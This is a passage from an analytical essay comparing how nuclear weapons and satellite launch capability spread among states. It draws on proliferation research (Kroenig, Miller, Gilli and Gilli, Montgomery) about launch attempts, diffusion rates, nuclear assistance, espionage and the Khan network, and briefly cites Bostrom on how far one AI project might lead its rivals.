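| Brazil | Three failures with its VLS-1 rocket. The last was an explosion at the launch site in August 2003 that killed 21 people. Brazil later cancelled the rocket. |
| Argentina | Scrapped a launcher based on its Condor missile in 1993. A new rocket, Tronador II, is due to fly in 2030. |
| South Africa | Tested its RSA-3 rocket three times in 1989 and 1990 without a satellite, and cancelled it in 1994. |
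| Iraq | Flew its Al-Abid rocket once, in December 1989, without working upper stages. It exploded after 45 seconds. |
| Taiwan | Has had plans for a launcher but has made no known attempt to reach orbit. |
| Spain | Abandoned its Capricornio rocket before a test planned for 1999 or 2000. A private company is now building another. |
| Australia | A private rocket flew for 14 seconds in July 2025. |

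On these figures, 14 of the 21 states that started work on a launcher have reached orbit, or 67 percent. Argentina, Taiwan and Spain never got as far as a test flight or a launch attempt, and without them the rate is 14 of 18, or 78 percent. By Bleek's count, 59 percent of the states that started a nuclear weapons programme got the bomb.

These rates are rough because, unlike the datasets on nuclear weapons, this list of launchers was not compiled by applying one definition to every country. It leaves out vaguer efforts, such as Egypt's plans for a launcher based on its missiles, and adding them would lower the rate. It also counts some projects as unsuccessful that may only be unfinished, as it would have counted Isar's in August 2026.

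Two of the seven could soon move to the other list. Spain's new rocket, Miura 5, has a target of the first half of 2027 for its first flight, according to Mediasat's *Spain’s PLD Space Signs First Commercial Miura 5 Launch Contract* (2026). In Australia, Gilmour Space's Eris, which fell back after 14 seconds, was the first Australian-made rocket to attempt to reach orbit from the country, according to the industry minister, Ayres, in *First launch attempt of Aussie made rocket*. The company was aiming for a second flight at the end of 2026, according to Space Connect's *Gilmour confirms expectation to conduct second test flight in late 2026* (2026).

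No state had joined the list after Germany by early November 2026. A second German company, Rocket Factory Augsburg, has put off its first launch until 2027 (Parsonson, 2026, *RFA Confirms Inaugural RFA ONE Launch Has Slipped to 2027*). That rocket will fly from Shetland, but its success would not add a state to the list, because Germany is already on it and Britain would only be the host.

As with the bomb, then, the number of successful states is small mainly because few states tried.

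### Owning a satellite without owning a rocket

More than eighty countries have operated a satellite, nearly six times as many as have launched their own, because countries can buy launches. The first successful flight of the German rocket Spectrum carried payloads from Germany, Norway, Austria, Slovenia and Bulgaria, of which only Germany has a launcher. Algeria hosted France's first orbital launch in 1965, but its own first satellite went up in 2002, on a Russian rocket launched from Russia.

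This makes the total of fourteen poor evidence that other countries could not have developed the technology. A country that wants weather pictures or a communications link can pay for a launch, which for most countries is far cheaper than developing a rocket. But it then depends on a seller that can refuse. The countries with the strongest reason to build a launcher are therefore those that expect refusal, want a missile, or care about prestige or a domestic industry. Nobody sells the use of a nuclear weapon in this way. The nearest equivalent is a nuclear-armed ally's promise of protection, which the ally can break when protection is most needed.

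### The overlap with the bomb

Eight of the fourteen states that have reached orbit have also built nuclear weapons:

| | Has reached orbit | Has not reached orbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Built nuclear weapons** | 8: Soviet Union, United States, United Kingdom, France, China, India, Israel, North Korea | 2: Pakistan, South Africa |
| **Never built them** | 6: Japan, Iran, Italy, South Korea, New Zealand, Germany | 177 other members of the United Nations |

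If the two capabilities were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one state in the top left box (10 × 14 / 193, or about 0.7). In all eight cases, the first nuclear device came before the first satellite launch. The gap ranged from under six years in China and France to more than twenty in Israel. India is a partial exception, because it reached orbit after its first nuclear test but before it had a usable weapon.

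The overlap is even larger if we count attempts. Of the 21 states on Jo and Gartzke's list of nuclear weapons programmes, twelve have reached orbit, and another five (Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, South Africa and Taiwan) are in the table of unsuccessful launchers. Of the roughly 170 countries that never had such a programme, only Italy and New Zealand have reached orbit.

One programme does not generally lead to the other. Germany's bomb project ended in 1945 and has no plausible connection with a start-up that reached orbit 81 years later. There are three explanations for why a state might do both, and these figures cannot separate them: large industrial economies are better able to do both, states with dangerous rivals have more reason to want both, and a state that builds long-range missiles for its warheads has already done much of the work on a launcher. Nuclear-armed missiles do not always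 lead to a satellite launcher, since Pakistan has such missiles but has never put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket.

The connection between nuclear weapons and satellite launch has also weakened. Seven of the first eight states to reach orbit built nuclear weapons, Japan being the exception. Of the six that have followed since 2009, only North Korea has built them. Nuclear powers used to acquire launchers along with their missiles, but companies can now also develop launchers to sell launches.

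This affects the argument from two technologies that few states acquired, because until 2009 the launch record largely covered the same few states as the nuclear record, with the same rivalries and much of the same hardware. It therefore adds less evidence than a fully separate case would. The later entrants are better evidence of how a dual-use technology spreads once it has a commercial market, but there are only six, and the two that gained the ability through private companies did so recently.

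## How fast did each capability spread, and is that typical of military technology?

The bomb and the satellite launcher spread at almost the same pace for their first thirty years. We can check this by counting the states that had each capability a given number of years after its first success. The first successes were the American nuclear test of July 1945 and the launch of Sputnik in October 1957.

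The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb by July 1955. France and China brought the total to five by July 1965. Israel, which probably had a weapon by 1966 or 1967, and India, which exploded a device in 1974, brought it to seven by July 1975. By July 2005, sixty years after the first nuclear test, the total was nine, including Pakistan and South Africa, although South Africa had dismantled its weapons by then. This total excludes North Korea, which first tested a weapon fifteen months later.

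The Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached orbit by October 1967. Japan, China and Britain followed by 1977, India by 1987, and Israel, Iran, Italy, North Korea and South Korea by October 2017, sixty years after the first satellite launch. New Zealand reached orbit less than four months later.

| Years after the first success | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bomb**, by first explosion or first usable weapon, whichever came sooner | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
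| Bomb, by usable weapon only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Bomb, by test only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Launch**, middle rule (14 states so far) | 3 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Launch, strict rule (11 states so far) | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The choice of definition hardly matters except in the last column. It took about 61 years for ten states to get the bomb and about 54 for ten to launch a satellite. Montgomery notes that Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could be a good thing, called that spread "glacial". The word describes the spread of satellite launch nearly as well.

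The two capabilities spread at different rates after about fifty years. No new state reached orbit between Israel in 1988 and Iran in 2009, but five more have done so since. No new state has built a nuclear weapon since 2006.

### The first mover's lead

The United States tested a nuclear weapon 49 months before the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union launched a satellite just under four months before the United States. Yet the third state followed the first after about seven years for nuclear weapons and eight for satellite launch, so the length of the first state's lead is a poor guide to how fast a capability spreads. The lead mostly reflects how close the main rival already was. In 1957 both superpowers were building large rockets, whereas in 1945 the Soviet nuclear programme was still short of uranium.

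In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these leads with four others. The table below gives his figures and adds the third state to acquire each technology, based on his dates.

| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap | Third | Years from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | UK, 1952 | 7 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 months | UK, 1957 | 5 |
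| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 | 8 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 | 42 |
| ICBM in service | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | UK, 1968 | 9 |
| Several warheads on one missile, each with its own target | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | UK, 1979 | 9 |

Human spaceflight had the shortest gap between the first and second states, and by far the longest wait for a third. Britain is in the ICBM row because it bought the American Polaris missile. China, the next state on the list, took twelve years.

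Some of the gaps depend on definitions, as Bostrom acknowledges. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953, and counting that test would cut the hydrogen bomb gap from three years to less than one. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is based on Alan Shepard's flight of May 1961, which did not reach orbit. If we count only orbital flights, the gap is ten months, because John Glenn flew in February 1962. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM in 1957, so the United States led in ICBMs only if we count missiles in service.

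Two other dates in Bostrom's original are doubtful. He dates Israel's first bomb to 1979, with a question mark, but most observers date it more than a decade earlier. Using his date would lower the thirty-year count to six. He also lists North Korea's failed satellite launch of 1998 as unconfirmed. His table covers only the ten states that built nuclear weapons, so it omits Japan and Iran.

Bostrom wanted to know whether one AI project could get decisively ahead of its rivals, and he inferred that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technology projects. The corrections above don't change this inference, because the gaps still run from months to about five years. But it covers only the second state to acquire each technology. It also rests on six technologies that both superpowers thought important enough to race for, which leaves out any that only one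 of them cared about. In many of these races, the follower had help from spies or published research.

### What a similar pace can show

The similar pace is some evidence against the view that the NPT is the main reason so few states have the bomb. Nuclear weapons have been under a treaty with inspections since 1970, but satellite launch never has, since the MTCR covers only exports.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect when the bomb was about 25 years old and six states had it. Three more states built it in the next 25 years. When satellite launch was 25 years old, in 1982, seven states could do it, and only Israel joined them in the next 25 years. The bomb therefore spread slightly faster than launch at the same age, whereas we would expect it to have spread more slowly if the treaty had been the main difference between the two cases.

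These numbers are too small to show that the treaty had no effect. None of the four states that first built the bomb after 1970 was a member at the time, and India and Pakistan never joined. We also can't infer from a count of nuclear states how many members would have built the bomb without the treaty.

Demand also differed, so the two capabilities could have spread at the same pace for different reasons. Launch may have stayed rare because most governments could buy launches, and the bomb because the treaty restrained a stronger demand for it. Barnhart's *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022) treats the Space Race as a race for prestige, and argues that such races can involve different states and happen at different times from arms races. Prestige and military motives overlapped, however. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes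 Sputnik as a civilian satellite built for prestige and science that also demonstrated the technology for intercontinental nuclear war.

### The same states, counted twice

One explanation for the match is that the two tasks were about equally hard. Both at first needed a large state programme, precise engineering and a tolerance for failure, so perhaps a similar number of states could manage each. This helps to explain why small and poor states stayed out, but not the timing for rich ones. Germany could have paid for a launcher decades before a German company built one.

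A better explanation is that largely the same states did both. Eight of the ten states that built the bomb also reached orbit, on average about 11 years after their first nuclear device. The first satellite launch came 12 years after the first bomb. If most nuclear states launch a satellite roughly a decade after their first device, and the count of launching states also starts roughly a decade later, the two counts will match almost automatically. Individual states vary widely around that average, but the counts are small enough for the averages to matter.

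Nuclear weapons and satellite launch spread at a similar pace mostly because the same small group of rival powers acquired both. Ten years after the first satellite launch, all 3 states with launch capability were states that have built nuclear weapons. Such states made up 5 of the 6 after 20 years, 6 of the 7 after 30 years and 8 of the 12 after 60 years.

Some of the similarity between the two counts could also be luck. Only about ten states acquired each capability in sixty years, so a few decisions could have changed either count substantially. If Sweden and Yugoslavia had finished the nuclear programmes they dropped in the 1960s, nine states instead of seven would have had the bomb after thirty years, and the two counts would be much less similar.

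### Technologies that spread further, or less far

People cite nuclear weapons and satellite launchers because few states acquired them, so even a real similarity in how the two spread would be weak evidence about military technology in general. Anyone who picks technologies that stayed rare will always find slow spread. To estimate how likely a new technology is to stay rare, we would need a list of technologies chosen without knowing how widely each one spread.

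In a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's notes on a chapter by Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues instead that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or perhaps stay within one country or coalition during a war. He reasons that owners normally gain by selling a technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. The danger of selling offsets this gain only when the buyer might be an enemy.

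Armed drones fit his account well. The United States carried out its first drone strike in Afghanistan in November 2001, according to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. Using data up to 2019, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted eighteen countries with armed drones in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*. When nuclear weapons and satellite launch were equally old, about 18 years, four states had the bomb and six could launch a satellite. In *Armed Drone Proliferation*, written for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Cole (2025) reported that 48 countries had larger, long-endurance armed drones by March 2025. The two drone counts come from different lists, so the increase between them is only approximate.

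The main reason for the difference is that armed drones were for sale. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied which countries sought and obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain armed drones, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the export market. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, according to SIPRI figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

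However, the drone figures count every country that owns drones, including many that bought them, while the figures for nuclear weapons and launchers count only countries that built their own. The closest equivalent in space to owning a drone is operating a satellite, which more than eighty countries have done. By that measure, space technology no longer looks unusually slow to spread, but nuclear weapons still do, because nobody sells finished ones.

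Strong encryption spread even further once the idea was public. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Bostrom recounts that British government cryptographers had known two of its central methods since the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy gave the British a lead of several years, about as long as the American lead with the bomb, but the knowledge still spread beyond a few states because academics worked it out independently and published it. The methods need only a computer, so there was no scarce ingredient like fissile material for governments to control.

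States gave up chemical weapons even though a country with an ordinary chemical industry has much of what it needs to make them. Germany began large-scale gas attacks in April 1915, and Britain replied with gas five months later. But only eight states declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and all eight had destroyed their declared stocks by 2023. These figures exclude stocks that states hid, but they still show that a small number of states having a weapon is weak evidence that it is hard to make.

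Advanced jet engines have spread less than their age and usefulness would suggest. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and reached orbit in 1970, but according to Girishankar and colleagues (2026), it still cannot produce a certified jet engine. No treaty forbids it from building one, and it has strong commercial reasons to try. Part of the explanation is that jet engines have to meet a higher standard. A state counts as able to launch satellites after reaching orbit once, but an airliner's engine has to run safely for thousands of hours.

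### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. In his theory, the more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it. States that cannot afford it look for a substitute, such as an alliance with a state that can.

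The theory needs both cost and organizational change to explain adoption. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, so money cannot explain why some armed groups adopted it and others never did. Aircraft carriers are expensive, but a navy that can afford one also has to learn a new way of fighting.

Armed drones fit the theory, since a state that can buy them cheaply can use them without rebuilding its armed forces. For nuclear weapons and satellite launchers, the main barrier was money. Both were very expensive to develop at first, but a fairly small, separate organisation could do the work without transforming the army. The theory also explains why states chose to rely on an ally's nuclear protection or buy launches, since both avoid the cost of development.

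The theory is better at predicting which states can adopt an innovation, and roughly how many will, than at explaining why states choose to adopt it or not. Many states that could have afforded the bomb never tried to build one. The theory also doesn't explain the decline in chemical weapons, because the states that destroyed them had already met the costs of acquiring them.

### Why copying became harder

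Latecomers might have an advantage because they can copy what the leader had to discover. Bostrom thinks the gap between leaders and followers has shortened over history. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to master porcelain.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have recently become harder to copy. They compare Imperial Germany with modern China. Germany matched HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. A century later, China had far better access to foreign technology but was still struggling to match American stealth fighters.

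Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential increase in complexity. One measure is software. The American F-4 fighter, which first flew in 1958, had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million, according to their *Military Technology* (2019). As a weapon gains parts that have to work together, it can fail in more ways and each part has less room for error. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

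Much of what a copier needs to solve such problems is tacit knowledge. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The copier also needs specialised suppliers and test facilities, which cost almost as much to build the second time.

This is convincing for stealth fighters and jet engines. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report for the US Defense Department, likewise found that the difficulty of copying advanced technology limited China's military progress, though it also quoted the department's view that China was at or near the frontier in many fields. But Gilli and Gilli also rely on two cases they chose themselves. Germany in 1906 was much closer to Britain's industrial level than China was to America's when China began its stealth programme, so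 some of the difference in outcomes may come from the countries rather than the weapons.

*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, a 2019 column in The Diplomat, raises the further objection that much of the spread that matters involves easier technologies, such as cruise and ballistic missiles. The objection is even stronger for the bomb. A fighter has to match the best aircraft an enemy has today, but a state that wants a nuclear deterrent can settle for a design close to that of 1945, and one that wants to reach orbit can use a rocket like those of the 1960s. Rising complexity therefore makes it harder to catch up with the leading nuclear and space powers, but it does not explain why so few states have even a basic bomb or launcher.

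## How much nuclear help did states get from one another?

A state that finds the bomb too hard to build alone can seek help from one that has already built it. The optimistic argument about control relies on such help having been rare, but whether it was depends on what counts as help. Leaving aside theft, which is a separate category, the most a state could give is a finished weapon for the recipient's own arsenal. Next in value is a weapon design or enough fissile material for a bomb, then a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium, and then civilian reactors and training.

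In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) compiled a dataset of sensitive nuclear assistance up to 2000. He included only transfers confirmed by at least two sources, and left out reactors, scientific exchanges, missiles and bombers. The table below covers only what each state received before its first weapon. It combines Kroenig's cases and a few others with the history of the wartime programmes in Ord's (2022) *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

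| State | What it received | Highest grade of deliberate help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ideas and early support from Britain and Canada | Shared research |
| Soviet Union | Thousands of pages of stolen British and American documents | Almost none; it relied on theft |
| United Kingdom | Experience from working on the American wartime project | Design knowledge, through joint work |
| France | No sensitive assistance in Kroenig's data | – |
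| China | Soviet parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and training, 1958–60 | Sensitive plants |
| Israel | A large reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design and training from France, 1959–65 | Weapon design |
| India | A research reactor from Canada and heavy water to run it from the United States | Civilian reactor |
| South Africa | No sensitive assistance in Kroenig's data | – |
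| Pakistan | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design from China, 1981–86; French help with reprocessing; stolen centrifuge plans | Weapon design and fissile material |
| North Korea | Enrichment technology from Pakistan, from about 1997 | Sensitive plant |

### From finished weapons down to reactors

No state gave any of the ten a finished weapon, so the claim that little changed hands is true for this level of help. The American bombs in Europe and the weapons that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited are not exceptions, because neither Washington nor Moscow chose to give them away.

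The claim is weaker for designs and fissile material. France gave Israel a weapon design, and China gave Pakistan both a design and highly enriched uranium, which is the closest any state has come to giving another a bomb. Britain is a third case if we count what its scientists learned while working on the American project. The Encyclopedia of Military Science says this experience made the first British bomb relatively cheap.

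Four of the ten states received enrichment or reprocessing plants, or important parts of them. This help may have mattered more than the designs, because fissile material is the bottleneck. The Soviet Union "loaned" China key components for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. It withdrew the help in 1960, after only two years. The withdrawal may have delayed China's bomb but came too late to stop it. The bomb China tested in 1964 used enriched uranium.

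India received only civilian help. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water, both for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 explosion. India therefore doesn't appear in Kroenig's data, although this may be the best-known case of foreign supplies being used to make a nuclear explosive.

Even the United States had help. For two years its scientists did not realise that the design they had in mind would fizzle. The British programme then told them about the problem and how to solve it. In 1941 Britain sent over a report concluding that a bomb was practical, but the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit helped to persuade the American government to commit to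 building a bomb. By Ord's figures, the United States spent over a hundred times as much on the work in the last three years of the war as in the three before.

If we include theft and research shared between allies, eight of the ten states had substantial outside help. The other two, France and South Africa, may also have had reactors or training from abroad, which Kroenig did not count.

Several recipients later became suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped North Korea. The centrifuges Pakistan sold came from plans stolen in the Netherlands, so these states were not simply passing on the same technology. Even so, a supplier that trusts its customer has to consider whom the customer might help twenty years later.

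### What the Soviet spies were worth

The Soviet Union learned more by spying than most states have learned from their allies. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of its bomb programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. A postwar Soviet estimate of the total was 10,000 pages. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of all the British work, at about the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied very detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb.

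Spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years, according to Ord. The programme took about six years from 1943, so spying shortened it by between a seventh and a quarter. The historian Richard Rhodes, who estimates two years, thinks most of the gain came from the spies' report in March 1943 that a reactor could make material for a bomb. The Soviet Union would otherwise have learned this in August 1945.

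Spying saved the Soviet programme an estimated one or two years, which is little for the amount of information stolen, partly because documents could not supply the uranium that the programme lacked. Kurchatov estimated that the uranium Soviet forces found in Germany brought forward the start of their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which matches the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying.

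The United States also made a good deal of information public. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published the Smyth Report, which described how it had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It wanted to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first edition accidentally mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the editors removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

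Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important secrets. Before 1945, a government considering a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb could be built, and nobody could withhold this information from later programmes. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards, even though its spies had already told it a great deal.

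### Why states gave help

Kroenig's dataset lists twelve recipients. Pakistan and Iran had two suppliers each, so there are fourteen pairs of supplier and recipient. This matches the at least fourteen transfers between 1958 and 2002 that Montgomery cites from Kroenig's later book. France supplied five recipients, China and Pakistan three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each. Italy and West Germany had no nuclear weapons, so a rule that bound only nuclear-armed states would not have applied to them.

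In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig explains this help by the strategic position of the supplier. A powerful state loses the most when others get the bomb, because it can no longer threaten or invade them so easily. A weaker state has less to lose. On this view, a state is more likely to help if:

- it is not much stronger than the recipient
- it shares an enemy with the recipient
- it is not very vulnerable to pressure from a superpower

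France and Israel fit this pattern well. Both regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, and France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Egypt supported. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but had few ways to stop the programme by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far it had gone. China had a similar reason to help Pakistan, since both were rivals of India.

Soviet help to China fits Kroenig's theory less well. The Soviet Union was much stronger than China and shared a long border with it, so by his logic it had more to fear from a Chinese bomb than most suppliers had from their customers' bombs. Kroenig argues that Moscow helped because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. That is reasonable, but it means the theory's conditions can conflict, and when they do, the theory does not predict what a state will do.

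West Germany and Brazil also had no obvious common enemy, and neither did Italy and Iraq. Oil could have been a motive in Iraq's case. In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether oil producers were more likely to receive civilian nuclear help and found no significant support for the idea. However, he tested civilian cooperation in general, and the motives for selling a reprocessing plant could be different.

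### Did the help make a difference?

Israel is the clearest case. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then supplied the important parts of a weapons programme, and by 1967 Israel had assembled its first bomb.

To find out whether this holds more generally, Kroenig estimated the risk that a state without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. He used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 percent, making it about eight times as high.

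States that got help may often have wanted a bomb already, so Kroenig reran the analysis on only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. The effect fell to a 338 percent increase in risk, or a little over four times the risk without help. When he instead compared the recipients with the most similar countries that had received no help, the recipients' risk was about thirteen times as high.

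These estimates are very imprecise because only three states in the data, China, Israel and Pakistan, received sensitive assistance and went on to build a bomb by 2000. Calculated from Kroenig's standard errors, the 95 percent range is about 2 to 28 times the risk for the main result and 1.1 to 17 times for countries with programmes. Leaving out any one of these states does not change the conclusion, but leaving out any two makes the effect statistically insignificant. Kroenig reports this and says it is not surprising with so few cases.

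A simple count makes the effect look much smaller. Sixteen of the states on Jo and Gartzke's list had a weapons programme at some point from 1958, when the first transfer took place:

| States with a programme in 1958 or later | Number | Built the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Received sensitive assistance | 8 | 4 |
| Did not | 8 | 3 |

The two groups differ by one success, North Korea, whose first bomb did not use the material that the help was meant to produce. If the count stops in 2000, as Kroenig's data do, each group has three successes. Unlike his models, a count like this can't adjust for differences between the states. But it shows that his result depends on those adjustments rather than on a clear difference in how often the two groups succeeded.

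The choice of adjustments is also open to challenge. In *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler repeat the analysis and report that broader measures of a state's capacity overturn the result. Kroenig measured industry by whether a country both made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Countries that met this threshold had about 31 times the risk of those that didn't, a far larger effect than that of foreign help. If this crude measure missed some differences in capacity, their effect could appear in the model as an effect of foreign help.

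Kroenig also treats Egypt inconsistently. He cites it as a state that failed to get a bomb because it could not find a serious supplier, but his table lists French help with reprocessing in 1980. He may have thought this help too small to matter. If so, his dataset gives it the same weight as everything France did for Israel.

On balance, the individual cases are better evidence than the statistics. France clearly sped up Israel's programme, and Chinese help was probably important to Pakistan. But a sensitive plant by no means guarantees a bomb, since eight of the twelve recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Libya, have never built one.

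### Did civilian reactors spread the bomb?

Civilian help was far more common, and researchers disagree about its effect. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that states with more agreements to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. When he later separated the agreements by type, those about nuclear energy were also associated with a greater likelihood of pursuing the bomb. The proposed reason is that civilian help trains scientists and provides equipment, so a weapons programme looks cheaper when a crisis comes.

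Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller therefore studied reactors instead of agreements. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

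| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

In the last two rows, the chance is more than twice as high for countries with a reactor in operation or under construction, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But 0.51 percent of Miller's 780 observations is only four programmes, and one of them is Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor was suspended. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 percent higher with an energy programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was not significant in any of his nine main models, and in seven of them the estimated odds were lower with an energy programme.

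Energy programmes made little clear difference to success either. Of the states that pursued the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. The result depends heavily on how North Korea is classified, because it briefly had foreign-designed power reactors under construction. If it counts as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50 percent for states with a programme and 29 percent for states without.

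Miller's explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but also create political obstacles. They attract inspectors and spies, and they leave a country dependent on foreign fuel and parts that suppliers can cut off. The United States used this leverage in the 1970s, when Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology that they said was for energy. In all five cases, it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or securing tighter safeguards.

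Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right because they measured different things. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors, one of which made the plutonium for India's first explosion. His findings show that a power station is not a strong warning sign, but they don't show that all civilian help is harmless. Kroenig also tested the effect of foreign help in building reactors, including research reactors, and found that recipients were if anything less likely to get the bomb. He suggests that states may have accepted the NPT's bargain and given up weapons in return for civilian technology.

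These results are all uncertain because there have been so few weapons programmes to study. Civilian help alone seldom led to a bomb, since dozens of countries received it and few tried to build one. But if a state decided to build a bomb, whether before or after receiving help, a reactor without adequate safeguards could supply fissile material, the scarcest ingredient.

### Why a blueprint is not enough

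Even a complete set of plans leaves out much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reproduces their distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge usually spreads through people working together.

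The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi retell Edward Teller's story that his colleague Eugene Wigner advised him not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected, and engineering skill turned out to be as important as physics.

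MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from this that if every state stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A later programme would have to rediscover much of the work instead of copying it.

Losing tacit knowledge would probably slow a capable state down without stopping it. Its scientists would still know that a bomb works, and they would have decades of published physics and better tools. The Manhattan Project had none of these advantages, and it still took only about three years once it had full government support.

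Tacit knowledge helps explain why some transfers achieved more than others. French engineers built the plant at Dimona, Israeli scientists trained in France, and Israeli observers attended French tests. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant there was working. In both cases the supplier sent or trained people as well as providing plans and equipment. A state that buys parts on the black market gets much less training and help from experts.

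### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network is usually the main example of how easily nuclear technology can spread. Between 1987 and 2002 it supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a weapon design to Libya. Kroenig counts these transfers as state assistance because he says Pakistan's leaders, including heads of state and army chiefs, actively supported them.

Pakistan seems to have given North Korea enrichment technology in order to get missiles. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes the exchange, citing unnamed officials from Pakistan, South Korea and the United States. North Korea provided its Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. Pakistan was short of foreign currency, and that same year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge plans and parts in return.

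Braun and Chyba feared that such deals would let developing countries supply one another with whatever each lacked. If nobody stopped these "proliferation rings", export controls in richer countries would eventually become irrelevant, and bombs would be quicker and cheaper to build.

Montgomery argues that the help slowed most of the programmes that received it. The centrifuge plans Khan had stolen were inaccurate and incomplete, and they showed a complicated machine that its European developer, Urenco, had already abandoned. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan nevertheless dropped a simpler centrifuge to pursue Khan's and had to change its other enrichment plans to suit. Montgomery cites an estimate that the design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for states that developed simpler machines on their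 own.

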